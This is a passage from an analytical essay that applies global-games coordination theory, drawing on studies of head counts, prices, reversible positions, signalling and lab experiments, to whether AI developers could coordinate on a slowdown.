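Errors in the count also matter when there is only one equilibrium. If $\sigma_\varepsilon=2$ and private noise is above 0.1, a slowdown holds up to $\theta=0.61$ when the count is accurate. An overcount of one standard deviation raises that limit to 0.78. An undercount of the same size lowers it to 0.41, so a slowdown at $\theta=0.6$ would fail because of the undercount. As with the asset whose payoff depends on the slowdown, better private evidence doesn't reduce this risk.

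The stretched scale keeps the mathematics tractable, but it overstates how much a count can reveal. On this scale, it is as easy to tell 99 per cent from 99.99 per cent as to tell 50 per cent from 92 per cent. No real head count could do that, especially in an industry with a handful of leading firms, where a single large mover would also complicate the analysis. The numerical limits are therefore specific to this model, but the feedback also appears in models that count plain shares.

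### Can anyone react to simultaneous moves?

There is an obvious objection to all this. If developers choose at the same time, none of them can see what the others have chosen before it chooses. Standard game theory rules out such reactions, and Angeletos and Werning acknowledge that their model, taken literally, conflicts with it. They defend it as a compact way to describe people who act on some information about others, or who can revise what they have done. They also quote two other economists, Minelli and Polemarchakis, who call it naive to take simultaneity literally. (Wolfgang Kuhle, whose own answer to the objection comes up below, cites the passage as if it called the observation of simultaneous moves naive, which is nearly the reverse.)

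Angeletos and Werning's 2004 paper offers a more solid reply in a second version of the model. A fraction $\mu$ of developers moves early, using only private signals. The rest move later, after seeing a noisy public count of how many early movers slowed. Nobody sees a move before it happens. The slowdown holds if a large enough share of developers across both groups slows.

Early movers follow a fixed cutoff, so late movers can read $\theta$ from the count just as before, with noise $\sigma_x\sigma_\varepsilon$. Early movers have a harder problem, since they must guess both $\theta$ and the count that the late movers will see. Angeletos and Werning prove that there is one equilibrium if

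$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2\sigma_x\ \ge\ \frac{1-\mu}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

and that there are several if

$$\sigma_\varepsilon^2\sigma_x\ <\ \frac{1-\mu-\mu\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

With $\sigma_x=0.05$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon=2$, there are certainly several equilibria if fewer than about 10 per cent of developers move early, and certainly only one if about 50 per cent or more do. Between those figures, neither condition applies. If the count is more accurate, with $\sigma_\varepsilon=0.5$, there are several equilibria even if 77 per cent of developers move early.

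The count now records only what early movers did, so late movers cannot change it and it works like a signal from outside the game. Late movers who see the same count can coordinate on either slowing or racing, whereas in the simultaneous game each count allowed only one response. As the share of early movers shrinks towards zero, this game can approximate the equilibria of the simultaneous game.

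Multiple equilibria are easiest to get when few developers move early, because the late movers are the ones who can use the count to coordinate, and the more of them there are, the more their expectations matter. But the model assumes that a count of a few early movers is as accurate a guide to $\theta$ as a count of many. That assumption works for a continuum of tiny players, but with real firms, three early movers would be a much less accurate guide to $\theta$ than thirty, so $\sigma_\varepsilon$ would rise as $\mu$ fell.

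### When each developer makes its own count

The discussion so far has assumed that all rivals see the same signal of one another's actions. They may instead get different evidence about one another from suppliers, job candidates or customers. Whether these private observations can restore multiple equilibria depends on whether the observed actions are final.

Dasgupta (2001), in *Coordination, Learning, and Delay*, studies investors choosing between a safe project and a risky one that succeeds only if enough of them invest in it. They can invest at once or wait. Those who wait see a noisy signal of how many invested early, but they earn less if the project succeeds because they hold the investment for less time. Angeletos and Werning, who took their stretched scale from this model, note that its signals are entirely private.

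That difference is enough to remove the extra equilibria in the example above. Suppose $\sigma_x=0.05$ and each late mover sees the early movers' share with its own independent error of size 2. This observation amounts to a second private signal of $\theta$, with noise 0.1. Combining the two signals reduces the late mover's private noise from 0.05 to about 0.045, so it is slightly better informed about $\theta$. But it can't use the observation to coordinate with the other late movers, because each sees a different reading. If they all saw the share with a common error of the same size, several equilibria would be possible when early movers were few.

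Dasgupta therefore finds a single equilibrium in threshold strategies when noise is small, whether the order of moves is fixed or chosen by investors. He cautions that this result depends on his set-up, because letting players learn from one another does not always preserve uniqueness. The later published version, *Coordination and delay in global games* (2007), also makes decisions irreversible and gives private information to those who wait.

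He also finds that observation can help people coordinate without creating a second equilibrium. As noise vanishes, the risky project is most likely to succeed when investors choose their own timing, less likely when everyone can invest only at the start, and least likely when some investors can invest only later. When timing is voluntary, investors whose evidence makes them confident go first, and their choice encourages the rest. A moderate cost of delay works best, because a small one leaves too few people willing to go first and a large one discourages latecomers.

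It is unclear whether this would carry over to a slowdown. In Dasgupta's model, late investors earn less than early ones. A developer that joined a slowdown late might well earn more than those that joined early, because it would have kept racing in the meantime. If so, few developers would want to go first.

#### Positions that can still change

The analysis changes if developers watch positions that rivals can still revise. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, model depositors who gather outside a bank before it opens. Each sees the queue imperfectly and can join or leave it. An equilibrium is a queue that nobody wants to join or leave, given what they can see. When the doors open, the people still in line withdraw their money. Grafenhofer and Kuhle see the same pattern in the non-binding test votes that parties hold before a final vote, and in the letters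 of intent that investors sign before a binding contract.

In the simplest version, relabelled for the slowdown, each developer gets one private signal of the margin by which the slowdown is succeeding or failing:

$$z_i=A-\theta+\sigma_m\,\varepsilon_i$$

The errors are independent, so there is no public signal at all. Developers slow if their signals are above some cutoff $z^*$, which means that the share slowing must satisfy

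$$A=\Phi\!\left(\frac{A-\theta-z^*}{\sigma_m}\right)$$

$A$ appears on both sides of the equation because developers are part of the crowd they observe. If $A$ rises by one percentage point, every developer's signal rises by the same amount, which moves up to $0.399/\sigma_m$ per cent of developers across the cutoff. When $\sigma_m$ is below 0.399, this response can exceed one percentage point, and the equation can have three solutions. Grafenhofer and Kuhle state this condition in terms of precision, as $1/\sigma_m^2>2\pi$. They compare the process to an epidemic, in which each new case produces further cases.

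The number 0.399 appears in both models because it is the peak height of the standard normal curve. In Angeletos and Werning's model it limits the product $\sigma_\varepsilon^2\sigma_x$, while here it limits the error with which a developer sees the margin. This limit is easy to meet, since the condition would still hold if a developer typically misjudged the margin by 35 percentage points.

A signal of the margin simplifies the mathematics, but it gives developers exactly the quantity they need. Grafenhofer and Kuhle therefore also consider separate private signals of $A$ and $\theta$. Suppose a developer's error in observing $A$ is always smaller than one half. Then, for any $t$ between 0 and 1, there is an equilibrium in which everyone slows if $\theta$ is below $t$ and nobody slows if it is not. When everyone slows, all observations of $A$ are above one half, and when nobody does, all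 are below it. Each developer can therefore tell what the others are doing and has every reason to do the same. Since this works for any $t$, there is a continuum of equilibria. With normally distributed errors, which can be arbitrarily large, there is still a continuum if the observations of $A$ are accurate enough.

Early movers who cannot change course have acted only on their private signals, so late movers who privately observe them get evidence about $\theta$ alone. By contrast, the length of a queue that people can still join or leave also depends on what its members expect of one another. If those expectations improve, the queue grows, and everyone sees it grow, even though each person observes it with a different error.

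In the original global game, learning $\theta$ more accurately does not help a developer see what the others are doing. Grafenhofer and Kuhle show that a private signal of $\theta$ is also a private signal of $\Phi^{-1}(A)$, and the error in that second signal has a standard deviation of one whatever the value of $\sigma_x$.

| | Everyone sees the same reading | Each developer sees its own |
|---|---|---|
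| Early moves are final | Several equilibria if noise is low and enough developers move late (Angeletos and Werning) | One threshold equilibrium when noise is small, in Dasgupta's model |
| Positions can still change | Several equilibria if $\sigma_\varepsilon^2\sigma_x<0.399$ (Angeletos and Werning) | Several equilibria if $\sigma_m<0.399$ (Grafenhofer and Kuhle) |

Actions can thus restore multiple equilibria by being publicly visible or by being reversible. A training pause that a developer can call off next week is reversible, so it belongs in the lower row of the table. A model whose weights the developer has already published belongs in the upper row, because the release can't be undone.

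### Preparing, scouting and executing

The queue model assumes that people eventually do what they were last seen doing. A depositor in line when the bank opens withdraws money. But a developer that signalled a slowdown might resume training as soon as its rivals had committed themselves.

Kuhle (2024), in *Games with Planned Actions and Scouting*, studies this gap between a plan and its execution. Each player prepares an action, gets a noisy report on what the other is preparing, and then either goes ahead or starts again. Neither acts until both are content with their positions. They then act simultaneously, but each already has some evidence about what the other will do. This answers the simultaneity objection more naturally than a queue that has settled down.

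Kuhle's game is matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two actions match and the other wins if they differ. This is a game of pure conflict, unlike the slowdown game, so its results don't carry over directly. It is still useful for thinking about developers tempted to exploit one another's restraint.

In Kuhle's basic game, if both players read each other's preparations correctly two times in three, each wins half the time. If one player can force both plans into effect when it chooses, which Kuhle calls having the initiative, it wins two times in three. The other player's reports are as accurate as before, but it can no longer use them to back out of a losing position. Similarly, being able to revise a slowdown protects a developer only if it can respond before a rival's sudden return to racing has done its damage.

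Players can also plant decoys. Suppose a scout is right three times in four, but its opponent can replace a true report with a false one a third of the time. The scout is then right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. In a slowdown, developers that want others to hold back could fake restraint. If everyone knew how common faking was, they could adjust the head count for it. Uncertainty about how many developers were faking would be harder to correct for, since it would act like a larger $\sigma_\varepsilon$ and could leave only one equilibrium. Unlike players of matching pennies, developers that sincerely want to slow gain when others can read their plans.

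### Lenders who knew that others would see

Field evidence on these mechanisms is scarce because researchers rarely see how the same people would have reacted to the same information in private. A change in Argentina's credit registry came close to providing that comparison. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2011) use it in *Public information and coordination* to test whether lenders react more strongly to bad news about a firm when other lenders will also see that news. Lenders have reason to coordinate because a loan to a struggling firm is riskier if its other banks are about to pull out.

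Every bank in Argentina reported to the central bank each month how much each borrower owed it, along with a rating from 1 (safest) to 5. Until 1998, the central bank generally shared a borrower's record with other lenders only if the borrower's total debt exceeded $200,000 or some bank had rated it 3 or worse. In April 1998 it announced that it would share nearly all records, going back to January, because CD-ROMs had made it cheap to distribute data on small borrowers. Delays held up the release until about July.

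For roughly three months, banks knew that ratings they had assigned in private would become public, but they had not yet seen other banks' ratings. The study compares firms that owed between $175,000 and $200,000, whose records were about to become public, with firms that owed between $200,000 and $225,000, whose records other banks could already see.

In the 2009 draft by Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, the announcement reduced a firm's debt by 15 per cent at banks that had rated it poorly, even though these banks had learned nothing new about the firm. The same firms' debt at banks that had rated them well did not fall during the waiting period, but it dropped sharply once those banks could see the poor ratings. The default rate also rose by 13 percentage points during the waiting period for firms that a bank had rated poorly.

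The cut in lending appeared only where a firm borrowed from several banks, which fits coordination better than other possible explanations, such as a bank's embarrassment at lending to a firm it had marked down. The setting also had no secondary market for loans, so no loan price already reflected the banks' combined information.

The study is good evidence that people act differently when they expect others to see the same information. It is weaker evidence of multiple equilibria, since a single equilibrium can also produce a response as moderate as a 15 per cent cut. It also does not isolate the effect of observing actions. The shared records listed each bank's outstanding loans as well as its ratings, so from July onwards banks could see both their rivals' opinions of a firm and their lending to it.

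The effects lasted beyond the release. Firms whose records became public ended up with about 8 per cent less debt on average, mainly because they were less likely to get new loans. This decline, too, appeared only among firms with more than one lender, and those firms later borrowed from fewer banks.

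## Conditions under which the equilibrium stays unique

Every version of the slowdown game so far comes down to one comparison, between the precision of what all developers see and the square root of the precision of what each sees alone. Multiple equilibria exist when

$$\frac{1/\sigma_z^2}{\sqrt{1/\sigma_x^2}}=\frac{\sigma_x}{\sigma_z^2}>\sqrt{2\pi}\approx 2.51$$

This is the Morris–Shin condition, rearranged to show what happens as private evidence improves. When private noise halves, the ratio halves for a signal from outside the game, doubles for a head count, and rises eightfold for the price of an asset that pays $\theta$. As private noise vanishes, multiple equilibria therefore return if public precision grows faster than the square root of private precision, and the equilibrium stays unique if it grows more slowly.

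Real developers would probably see both an outside signal and a head count, in which case the precisions of the two add. Angeletos and Werning note that an extra outside signal only strengthens the case for multiple equilibria. For example, if the head count has noise $\sigma_\varepsilon=2$ and the outside signal has noise 0.5, there are several equilibria when private noise is below about 0.12 or above about 0.50, and only one between those values.

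When private evidence is precise, the equilibrium stays unique only if something limits the precision of the public signal or the signal has some effect besides informing people.

### Noise that better evidence cannot remove

Few assets pay exactly what a trader has evidence about. A chipmaker's shares also depend on its management, its factories and trade policy. Angeletos and Werning cover this in an appendix, where the asset pays $\theta$ plus a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma_d$ that nobody can predict. A trader with signal $x$ who faces price $p$ now buys

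$$k=\frac{x-p}{\gamma\left(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_d^2/\delta\right)}$$

where $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight the trader puts on its own signal when it estimates $\theta$. Without the outside noise, there is no limit to these bets as $\sigma_x$ falls. With it, even a trader who knows $\theta$ perfectly could lose money on the asset, so it never bets more than $(x-p)/(\gamma\sigma_d^2)$. Random supply therefore keeps moving the price, and the price's noise as a signal of $\theta$ can't fall below $\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon\sigma_d^2$. Once private noise is small enough, there is only one equilibrium.

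The table gives the ratio $\sigma_x/\sigma_p^2$ for $\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon=5$, the value used earlier for this asset.

| Private noise $\sigma_x$ | Asset pays exactly $\theta$ | Asset pays $\theta$ plus noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 2.6 |
| 0.05 | 320 | 7.6 |
| 0.01 | 40,000 | 3.7 |
| 0.005 | 320,000 | 2.0 |

With the outside noise, several equilibria exist only while $\sigma_x$ is between about 0.007 and 0.2. Uniqueness returns when private evidence is perfect, but relying on that result alone can mislead in practice, because there is a wide range in which better private evidence still creates a second equilibrium.

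When Angeletos and Werning add the same kind of noise to the asset whose payoff depends on how many developers slow, multiple equilibria survive in the limit. The payoff before the outside noise is $-\Phi^{-1}(A)$, which equals $(\theta-x^*)/\sigma_x$ when developers slow below the cutoff $x^*$. If $\sigma_x$ is 0.2, a difference of 0.01 in $\theta$ changes this payoff by 0.05. If $\sigma_x$ is 0.01, the same difference changes it by 1, because the number of developers who slow changes more sharply around the cutoff. The part of the payoff that traders can predict gets larger while the outside noise stays the same size, so the noise no longer limits how much they trade on their information.

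In this second market, outside noise makes the price a worse signal, but only by a fixed factor. With $\gamma\sigma_\varepsilon=1$ and outside noise of 1, the price's noise is about 2.2 times private noise instead of equal to it. Multiple equilibria then require $\sigma_x$ below about 0.08 instead of 0.40.

I would not lean hard on this survival result outside the model, since it comes from a payoff without upper or lower limit.

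 A chipmaker's profits can rise only so far once everyone is racing, and at that point outside noise could matter again.

Outside noise also comes in when developers watch something their rivals did earlier, for partly different reasons. The following numbers are only an illustration and do not come from Angeletos and Werning. Suppose everyone sees a noisy count of how many rivals cut their compute orders last year. Those cuts reflected how hard a slowdown looked then, which differs from today's $\theta$ by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma_d$. As a signal of today's $\theta$, the count has variance

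$$\sigma_z^2=\sigma_d^2+\sigma_x^2\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

With $\sigma_x=0.05$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon=2$, the second term is 0.01. If last year's difficulty is also today's ($\sigma_d=0$), the ratio is $0.05/0.01=5$, which is above the cutoff of 2.51, and there are several equilibria. If $\sigma_d=0.5$, the ratio falls to $0.05/0.26$, or about 0.19, and the equilibrium is unique. A much smaller mismatch is enough at this level of counting error, since $\sigma_d=0.1$ leaves a single equilibrium however precise private evidence is.

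A count of the developers who are slowing now measures participation, which is what each developer wants to predict. Old or loosely related activity matches participation less closely, so it is much less likely than current activity to create a second equilibrium, even when everyone can see both.

### Evidence with more than one dimension

All these models give each player a single private number, so once everyone learns the average, they have no reason left to disagree. Morris and Shin (2005), in *Endogenous Public Signals and Coordination*, suspected that this simplification makes public signals look more powerful than they are, since real prices don't seem to reveal everything traders know.

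They give each player two private signals of $\theta$. Each signal contains one error shared by all players, because they draw on the same source, and another specific to the player. For a developer, one source might be published evaluations of AI models and the other its dealings with regulators. Now suppose a poll publishes the average of all players' estimates of $\theta$.

Each individual weights the two sources by how reliable they are to that individual, which depends on both shared and individual errors. Someone who could pool everyone's evidence would weight them differently, because individual errors average out in a large population and only the shared errors remain. Suppose the evaluations have a shared error with standard deviation 0.1 and individual errors with standard deviation 0.3, while for the regulators these are 0.2 and 0.1. Individuals then put a third of their weight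 on the evaluations and two thirds on the regulators, but the best pooled estimate puts four fifths on the evaluations.

A poll result of 0.6 could therefore mean that both sources average 0.6, so the best pooled estimate is also 0.6. It could also mean that the evaluations average 0.8 and the regulators 0.5, so the best estimate is 0.74. Developers can't tell from the poll alone which case they are in, so they keep using their private signals and keep disagreeing. Morris and Shin find that this remains true even when private signals become arbitrarily accurate.

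A market price is also one number, but it doesn't fail in this way, at least in the market that Angeletos and Werning use. As random supply disappears, the price comes to weight the two sources exactly as someone with everyone's evidence would. Morris and Shin explain that traders in this market have no reason to trade except information. If the price left out something a trader knew, that trader would want to trade on it. But everyone knows that there are no gains from trade, so in the limit nobody trades, and this can happen only if the price already reflects everything traders know.

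Morris and Shin call this result surprisingly robust, but they expect it to break down when people have other reasons to trade, such as hedging. Chip shares would be an example, since investors hold them for many reasons. A head count seems closer to the poll, since a developer may slow because it is worried by its safety results or because it expects regulation, and the count doesn't distinguish between the two.

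The poll example undermines the assumption that better private evidence automatically makes any public summary precise, but none of this proves that the equilibrium is unique. Morris and Shin could not solve the coordination game itself with two-dimensional signals, before or after the poll. A public signal can also restore multiple equilibria without creating common knowledge, as the noisy prices and counts in Angeletos and Werning's models do.

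### How the market works

The square-root test assumes that players read the public signal but don't affect it. Tarashev (2003), in *Currency Crises and the Informational Role of Interest Rates*, studies a currency market where the public signal's precision grows fast enough to pass the test for multiple equilibria, but the equilibrium can still be unique.

In his model, the gap between domestic and foreign interest rates adjusts until traders hold the available supply of domestic bonds. The central bank devalues if the pressure on it exceeds a limit that rises with $\theta$, the strength of the economy. Pressure is the net outflow of reserves, which ranges from −1 to 1, plus $w$ times the interest gap, which ranges from 0 to 1. The interest gap reveals $\theta$ with noise $\sigma_x\sigma_u$, where $\sigma_u$ measures how erratic bond supply is. This noise has the same form as the noise in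 a head count, so public precision rises in step with private precision.

But a higher interest rate hurts the bank by straining the domestic economy and helps it by attracting money into domestic bonds, which brings in reserves. A trader who sees the rate rise therefore can't easily tell whether the peg has weakened. Better private evidence gives each trader a more precise view of $\theta$, which makes coordination easier. It also brings traders' signals closer together, so reserve flows respond more strongly to the rate and the rate's overall effect becomes harder to judge. In Tarashev's model, these two effects of better evidence cancel out.

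When private signals are very precise, there is one equilibrium if and only if

$$w<2\quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_u^2\ge\frac{w^2}{4-w^2}$$

This condition doesn't depend on private noise. If $w=1$, uniqueness requires $\sigma_u$ to be at least 0.58, and if $w=1.5$, at least 1.13. If $w$ is 2 or more, the strain from high rates dominates, and no amount of variability in supply is enough for uniqueness. The model thus covers the range between two cases that Hellwig and colleagues treat separately, one where a bank gives up its peg because of high interest rates and one where it does so because of lost reserves.

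The central bank in Tarashev's model can also change the outcome by trading bonds. If the economy is sound, offsetting part of the supply shock makes the interest rate a better signal of that soundness and calms the market. If the bank offsets too much of the shock, $\sigma_u$ falls below the limit, and a shift in traders' expectations alone could break the peg. A campaign to make developers' restraint more visible could likewise help up to a point and then make a collapse of confidence possible.

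The rules of trading also affect whether the equilibrium is unique. In Angeletos and Werning's market, traders specify how much they would buy at each price, so they never pay a price they did not foresee. Challe and Chrétien (2018), in *Market microstructure, information aggregation and equilibrium uniqueness in a global game*, let informed traders place market orders, which fix a quantity and leave the price open. In the 2015 working paper, competing market makers then set the price. A trader who doesn't know what it will pay takes a risk even if it knows $\theta$ well, so it bets less on its evidence. The price then pools information more slowly, which makes multiple equilibria less likely and may make the outcome of the coordination game less erratic.

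Prices can even become less informative as the players' private evidence improves. This may happen in markets with risk-averse traders, where players' uncertainty about one another affects how much the price reveals. The drop in public precision works against multiple equilibria, so Morris and Shin's original uniqueness result holds when private evidence is precise, the case for which they first derived it.

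Even a price may not be fully public. Morris and Shin point out that traders see prices at different times and can't trade unlimited amounts at the price on the screen.

### Checking the condition without measuring noise

A practical objection to this whole discussion is that nobody can identify an AI company's "private signal" and measure its standard deviation. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, discuss the general complaint, which they credit to the economist Christopher Sims, that arguments about the relative precision of noisy signals have no clear meaning if we don't know what those signals are in real life.

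Morris and Shin consider what people believe about their rank, meaning how their own signal compares with everyone else's. A student who knows only her own exam score may take a higher score to mean that she did better than most, or that the exam was easy and she is still in the middle. Similarly, a speculator who loses money when a central bank raises interest rates has to ask how typical those losses are. Morris and Shin prove, under some technical assumptions, that the game has one outcome if players' beliefs about their rank don't change with their signals and everybody is certain of this. It also has one outcome if a higher signal makes a player believe they rank lower.

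Normally distributed signals with public information break this condition to some degree, because each developer can compare its own signal with the public one. Suppose the public signal is 0.6 and both public and private noise are 0.2. A developer whose own signal is 0.8 then sees a 76 per cent chance that most others have lower signals, while a developer at 0.4 sees a 24 per cent chance. If private noise falls to 0.01, these chances become about 52 and 48 per cent. Both developers then consider themselves typical, and the second equilibrium disappears.

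This turns an unmeasurable ratio into something one could at least ask people about. A survey could ask whether a laboratory that finds a safety problem harder than it thought concludes that it is unusually pessimistic, or that its rivals have probably found the same thing. If such news doesn't change its view of its own place in the field, the case for a single equilibrium is stronger. The answers would still be rough, and no survey could establish the certainty about everyone else's beliefs that the theorem also requires.

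### Predictions that hold in every equilibrium

In Angeletos and Pavan's model, the public signal is a costly action by a policy maker who knows its own strength, such as a central bank that can raise interest rates before speculators move. They let an arbitrary random event pick the equilibrium, ask what an outside observer could still predict, and find predictions that hold in every equilibrium.

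Weaker policy makers are more likely to lose, and only those of intermediate strength intervene. As speculators become better informed, the probability of intervention shrinks towards zero. A policy maker that could commit to a policy before learning its own strength could guarantee a single equilibrium, but it would want to do so only if it expected to be strong. Weak policy makers are better off keeping the option to intervene, even though that option creates the multiple equilibria.

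If everyone knows the policy maker's strength, almost any pattern of outcomes is possible. If each player instead observes that strength with a little private noise, only a very small part of those outcomes remains possible.

In games with prices and head counts, either outcome remains possible for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as noise vanishes, but an observer can predict the outcome for some values of $\theta$ when noise is moderate. In the earlier head-count example, where an accurate count allowed several outcomes only for $\theta$ between about 0.41 and 0.70, a slowdown would hold in every threshold equilibrium at $\theta=0.3$ and fail in every one at $\theta=0.8$.

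Angeletos and Pavan also suspect that a sufficiently rich change to what players know could select a single equilibrium in their game, but different changes would probably select different equilibria. An observer who didn't know which change described the real world would be about as uncertain as one who faced several equilibria, so formal uniqueness matters less for forecasting than for theory.

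### What people do in the laboratory

If the theory is right about people, their behaviour should be harder to predict when they have public rather than private information. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), in *The Theory of Global Games on Test*, ran coordination games in which subjects either all had the same information about the state of the game or each had a private signal of it. They also varied the payoffs.

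Behaviour differed only slightly between sessions with common information and those with private information. With common information, subjects still coordinated on threshold strategies, although theory permits many outcomes. Their thresholds deviated from the global-game solution towards the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which is best for everyone. With private information, thresholds were closer to the global-game solution. Thresholds were about equally predictable in both kinds of session.

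The subjects with common information settled on a rule even though almost anything could be self-fulfilling in their game. This casts doubt on the view that a second equilibrium means instability. The experiment also suggests that people with shared information may attempt worthwhile but risky joint projects more often than the global-game solution implies, which is encouraging for a slowdown.

In these sessions, however, the information came from the experimenters, not from the subjects' own actions. A group that can watch its number of participants change could tip in ways that a group given a fixed public fact does not. The experiment is therefore much more relevant to whether multiple equilibria make behaviour erratic than to whether observing the number of participants creates those equilibria.

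The global-game solution predicted how subjects responded when the payoffs changed. For the slowdown game, it similarly predicts that more difficult slowdowns can succeed if players lose less by slowing. Someone who wants a slowdown to succeed could therefore try to reduce those losses without first determining how many equilibria the game has.

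## When the signal comes from one or a few large developers

Nearly every result so far assumes very many small players. Their private errors cancel out in the total, so the number who act depends only on $\theta$ and any noise the modeller adds. No player can change that number noticeably, so none acts to influence what the others see. Neither simplification is safe for AI, where a few companies train the most capable models and watch each other individually.

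### Three slow and one races

Suppose each developer has evidence about whether a slowdown is warranted, that evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, and every developer follows it. If slowing is warranted, 70 per cent of a huge population would slow, and anyone who saw that share would know that slowing was warranted. With only four developers, two or fewer would slow in 35 per cent of cases.

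Everyone sees the same four choices, so this bad luck works like the shared error $\sigma_\varepsilon$ in a head count. On the stretched scale used earlier, it is roughly 0.6 near an even split, which is low enough to allow several equilibria at most plausible levels of private noise. The head-count model isn't built for four players, so this is only weak evidence that having few players doesn't restore uniqueness on its own.

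Now suppose three of the four slow and one races. An onlooker who began at even odds multiplies them by 7/3 for each developer that slowed and by 3/7 for the one that raced:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3\times\frac{0.3}{0.7}=\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^2\approx 5.44$$

Odds of 5.44 to 1 are a probability of about 84 per cent, assuming that each developer acted on its own evidence. If two of the three merely copied the first, their three choices contain only one piece of evidence. If the racer would have raced whatever its evidence, perhaps because it needed the revenue, the onlooker can ignore its choice, and the belief is only 70 per cent. If the racer did act on its evidence, the two pieces of evidence cancel and the belief returns to 50 per cent.

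An onlooker usually can't tell who copied. If it starts out thinking copying and independence are equally likely, and counts the racer's choice as evidence, it ends up at 58 per cent. That is below the midpoint between 50 and 84 because three matching choices are a sign of copying.

Copying rivals can be sensible. Suppose developers choose in turn, and each slows if it thinks a slowdown is more likely than not to be warranted. If the first two slow on their own evidence, a third whose evidence favours racing still puts the probability that a slowdown is warranted at 70 per cent. It therefore slows too, and the fourth developer learns nothing from its choice.

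A developer that slows down only because it is copying another adds no evidence about the danger, but it still counts towards participation. If a slowdown needs 70 per cent of developers, three out of four are enough, even if two of those three never looked at a safety result. An observer therefore has to assess separately whether the choices are evidence of danger and whether they make the slowdown likely to hold.

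Separating influence from a shared cause is also hard in the field. Boudreau et al. (2025), in *Leaders in Social Movements*, note that evidence on how leaders mobilise groups is scarce outside the laboratory, partly because a supposed leader's behaviour may only reflect what the group was already doing. If three developers slowed in the same month, the later two might have followed the first, or all three might have reacted to the same accident.

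A large developer may also have better evidence than the rest. If its evidence is right 90 per cent of the time, its decision to slow moves an onlooker's belief from 50 to 90 per cent, further than the three independent choices and the racer did together. But a developer that knows this has a reason to slow just to influence onlookers. If the onlooker thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the developer would slow regardless of its evidence, the same decision moves the belief only to 70 per cent.

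The one-in-three figure is an assumption. To estimate how often a developer would act to influence observers, we have to know what it wants from them.

### A costly move by someone with something to defend

Angeletos and Pavan's policy maker, who can raise interest rates before speculators move, comes from an earlier model in *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006). A central bank knows its own strength $\theta$, the share of speculators needed to break its currency peg. It sets an interest rate, which is what a speculator pays to attack. The speculators see the rate and their own noisy signals of $\theta$, then simultaneously decide whether to attack. If the peg survives, the bank gets $\theta$ minus the size of the attack. Raising the rate reduces the bank's payoff whether or not the peg survives.

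As in Angeletos and Pavan's version, the game would have one equilibrium if the bank had to set the rate before learning $\theta$. At a rate of 0.4, the peg would fall whenever $\theta$ was below 0.6.

If the bank knows its strength when it sets the rate, many more equilibria are possible. In one, speculators ignore the rate, so the bank never raises it because doing so would waste money. In others, speculators hold back once the rate reaches a particular level, and a bank of middling strength raises the rate to exactly that level. A weaker bank doesn't because it would gain too little to justify the expense, and a stronger one doesn't because the attack it faces is too small to be worth preventing. Any level up to a limit can play this role, so there is a continuum of equilibria.

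Suppose that private noise is 0.1 and that raising the rate to the level that deters speculators costs the bank 0.3. Then the bank raises the rate if $\theta$ is between 0.30 and 0.44, and the peg falls only below 0.30. At $\theta=0.5$ the bank does nothing and its peg survives, whereas in the equilibrium where speculators disregard the rate, its peg falls, also without intervention. This is because speculators attack on signals below 0.38 in the first equilibrium and below 0.63 in the second.

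What speculators learn from the bank's move depends on the equilibrium, whereas a price in Angeletos and Werning's markets carried the same information about $\theta$ in every equilibrium. A rate rise reveals middling strength if speculators expect only middling banks to raise rates, but it might reveal nothing in another equilibrium.

The result is fairly robust. Several equilibria remain if each speculator sees the rate with its own small error, and also if the rate rise only costs the bank money without making an attack more expensive. But Angeletos and colleagues show that the result requires both a revealing move and a crowd that has to coordinate. If the bank faced one opponent big enough to break the peg alone, that opponent would attack whenever $\theta$ was below 1, and there would be a single outcome as noise vanished.

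### A first mover who wants company

Panagiotis Kyriazis and Edmund Lou reached a more hopeful conclusion in a preliminary draft, *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022). In their model, an informed leader moves first and everyone wants the same thing. The leader's visible action can then leave only one equilibrium, which is fully efficient.

Relabelled for AI, the game has one leading developer and $n$ followers, with $n$ at least two. The leader knows $v$, the value of slowing when everyone does. (A high $v$ is good news, whereas a high $\theta$ has meant a difficult slowdown.) It slows or races and cannot take the choice back. The followers see this choice, get private signals of $v$ with noise $\sigma$, and decide at once. A developer that slows gets

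$$v+(\text{number of others that slow})/n-1$$

and one that races gets zero. With two followers, each developer gets $v$ if all three slow and $v-0.5$ for slowing if one of the others races.

Suppose the followers believe that the leader slows only if $v$ is above zero. If they see it slow, they can rule out every negative value. This raises their estimates of $v$ and changes their beliefs about how optimistic the other follower is. A follower with a signal of exactly zero would normally think the other is equally likely to be more or less optimistic. Now it knows that $v$ is higher than its own signal, so it puts the chance that the other is less optimistic at one in four.

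Whether that is enough depends on the noise. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.2 and this follower fears that the other will race on any signal below zero. Its estimate of $v$ is 0.16, which exceeds the expected loss from slowing while the other races (a quarter of 0.5, or 0.125), so it slows. If $\sigma$ is 0.1, its estimate of $v$ is only 0.08, because it already knew from its own evidence that $v$ was close to zero. The expected loss is still 0.125, so it races.

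For a follower with signal $x$ that fears everyone less optimistic will race, the comparison is

$$x+\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(x/\sigma)}{\Phi(x/\sigma)}\quad\text{against}\quad\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{\Phi(x/\sigma)}{2}$$

The left side is the estimate of $v$ after seeing the leader slow, and the right side is the expected loss. If the left side is larger for every possible signal, no such fear can sustain itself, and all followers imitate the leader. Solving for the noise at which this happens gives

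$$\sigma>0.343\,\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 0.17 with two followers, 0.26 with four and 0.34 with very many. A small field is easier to lead, because the leader's own participation counts for more in it.

Here the leader can be sure that followers will follow only if they are fairly ignorant, whereas in standard global games precise private evidence removes the second equilibrium. *It's Not Always the Leader's Fault* (Kyriazis and Lou, 2023), which replaced the draft, emphasizes the result that well-informed followers may refuse to follow, and that a leader who fears this may not act even when it knows that acting would benefit everyone.

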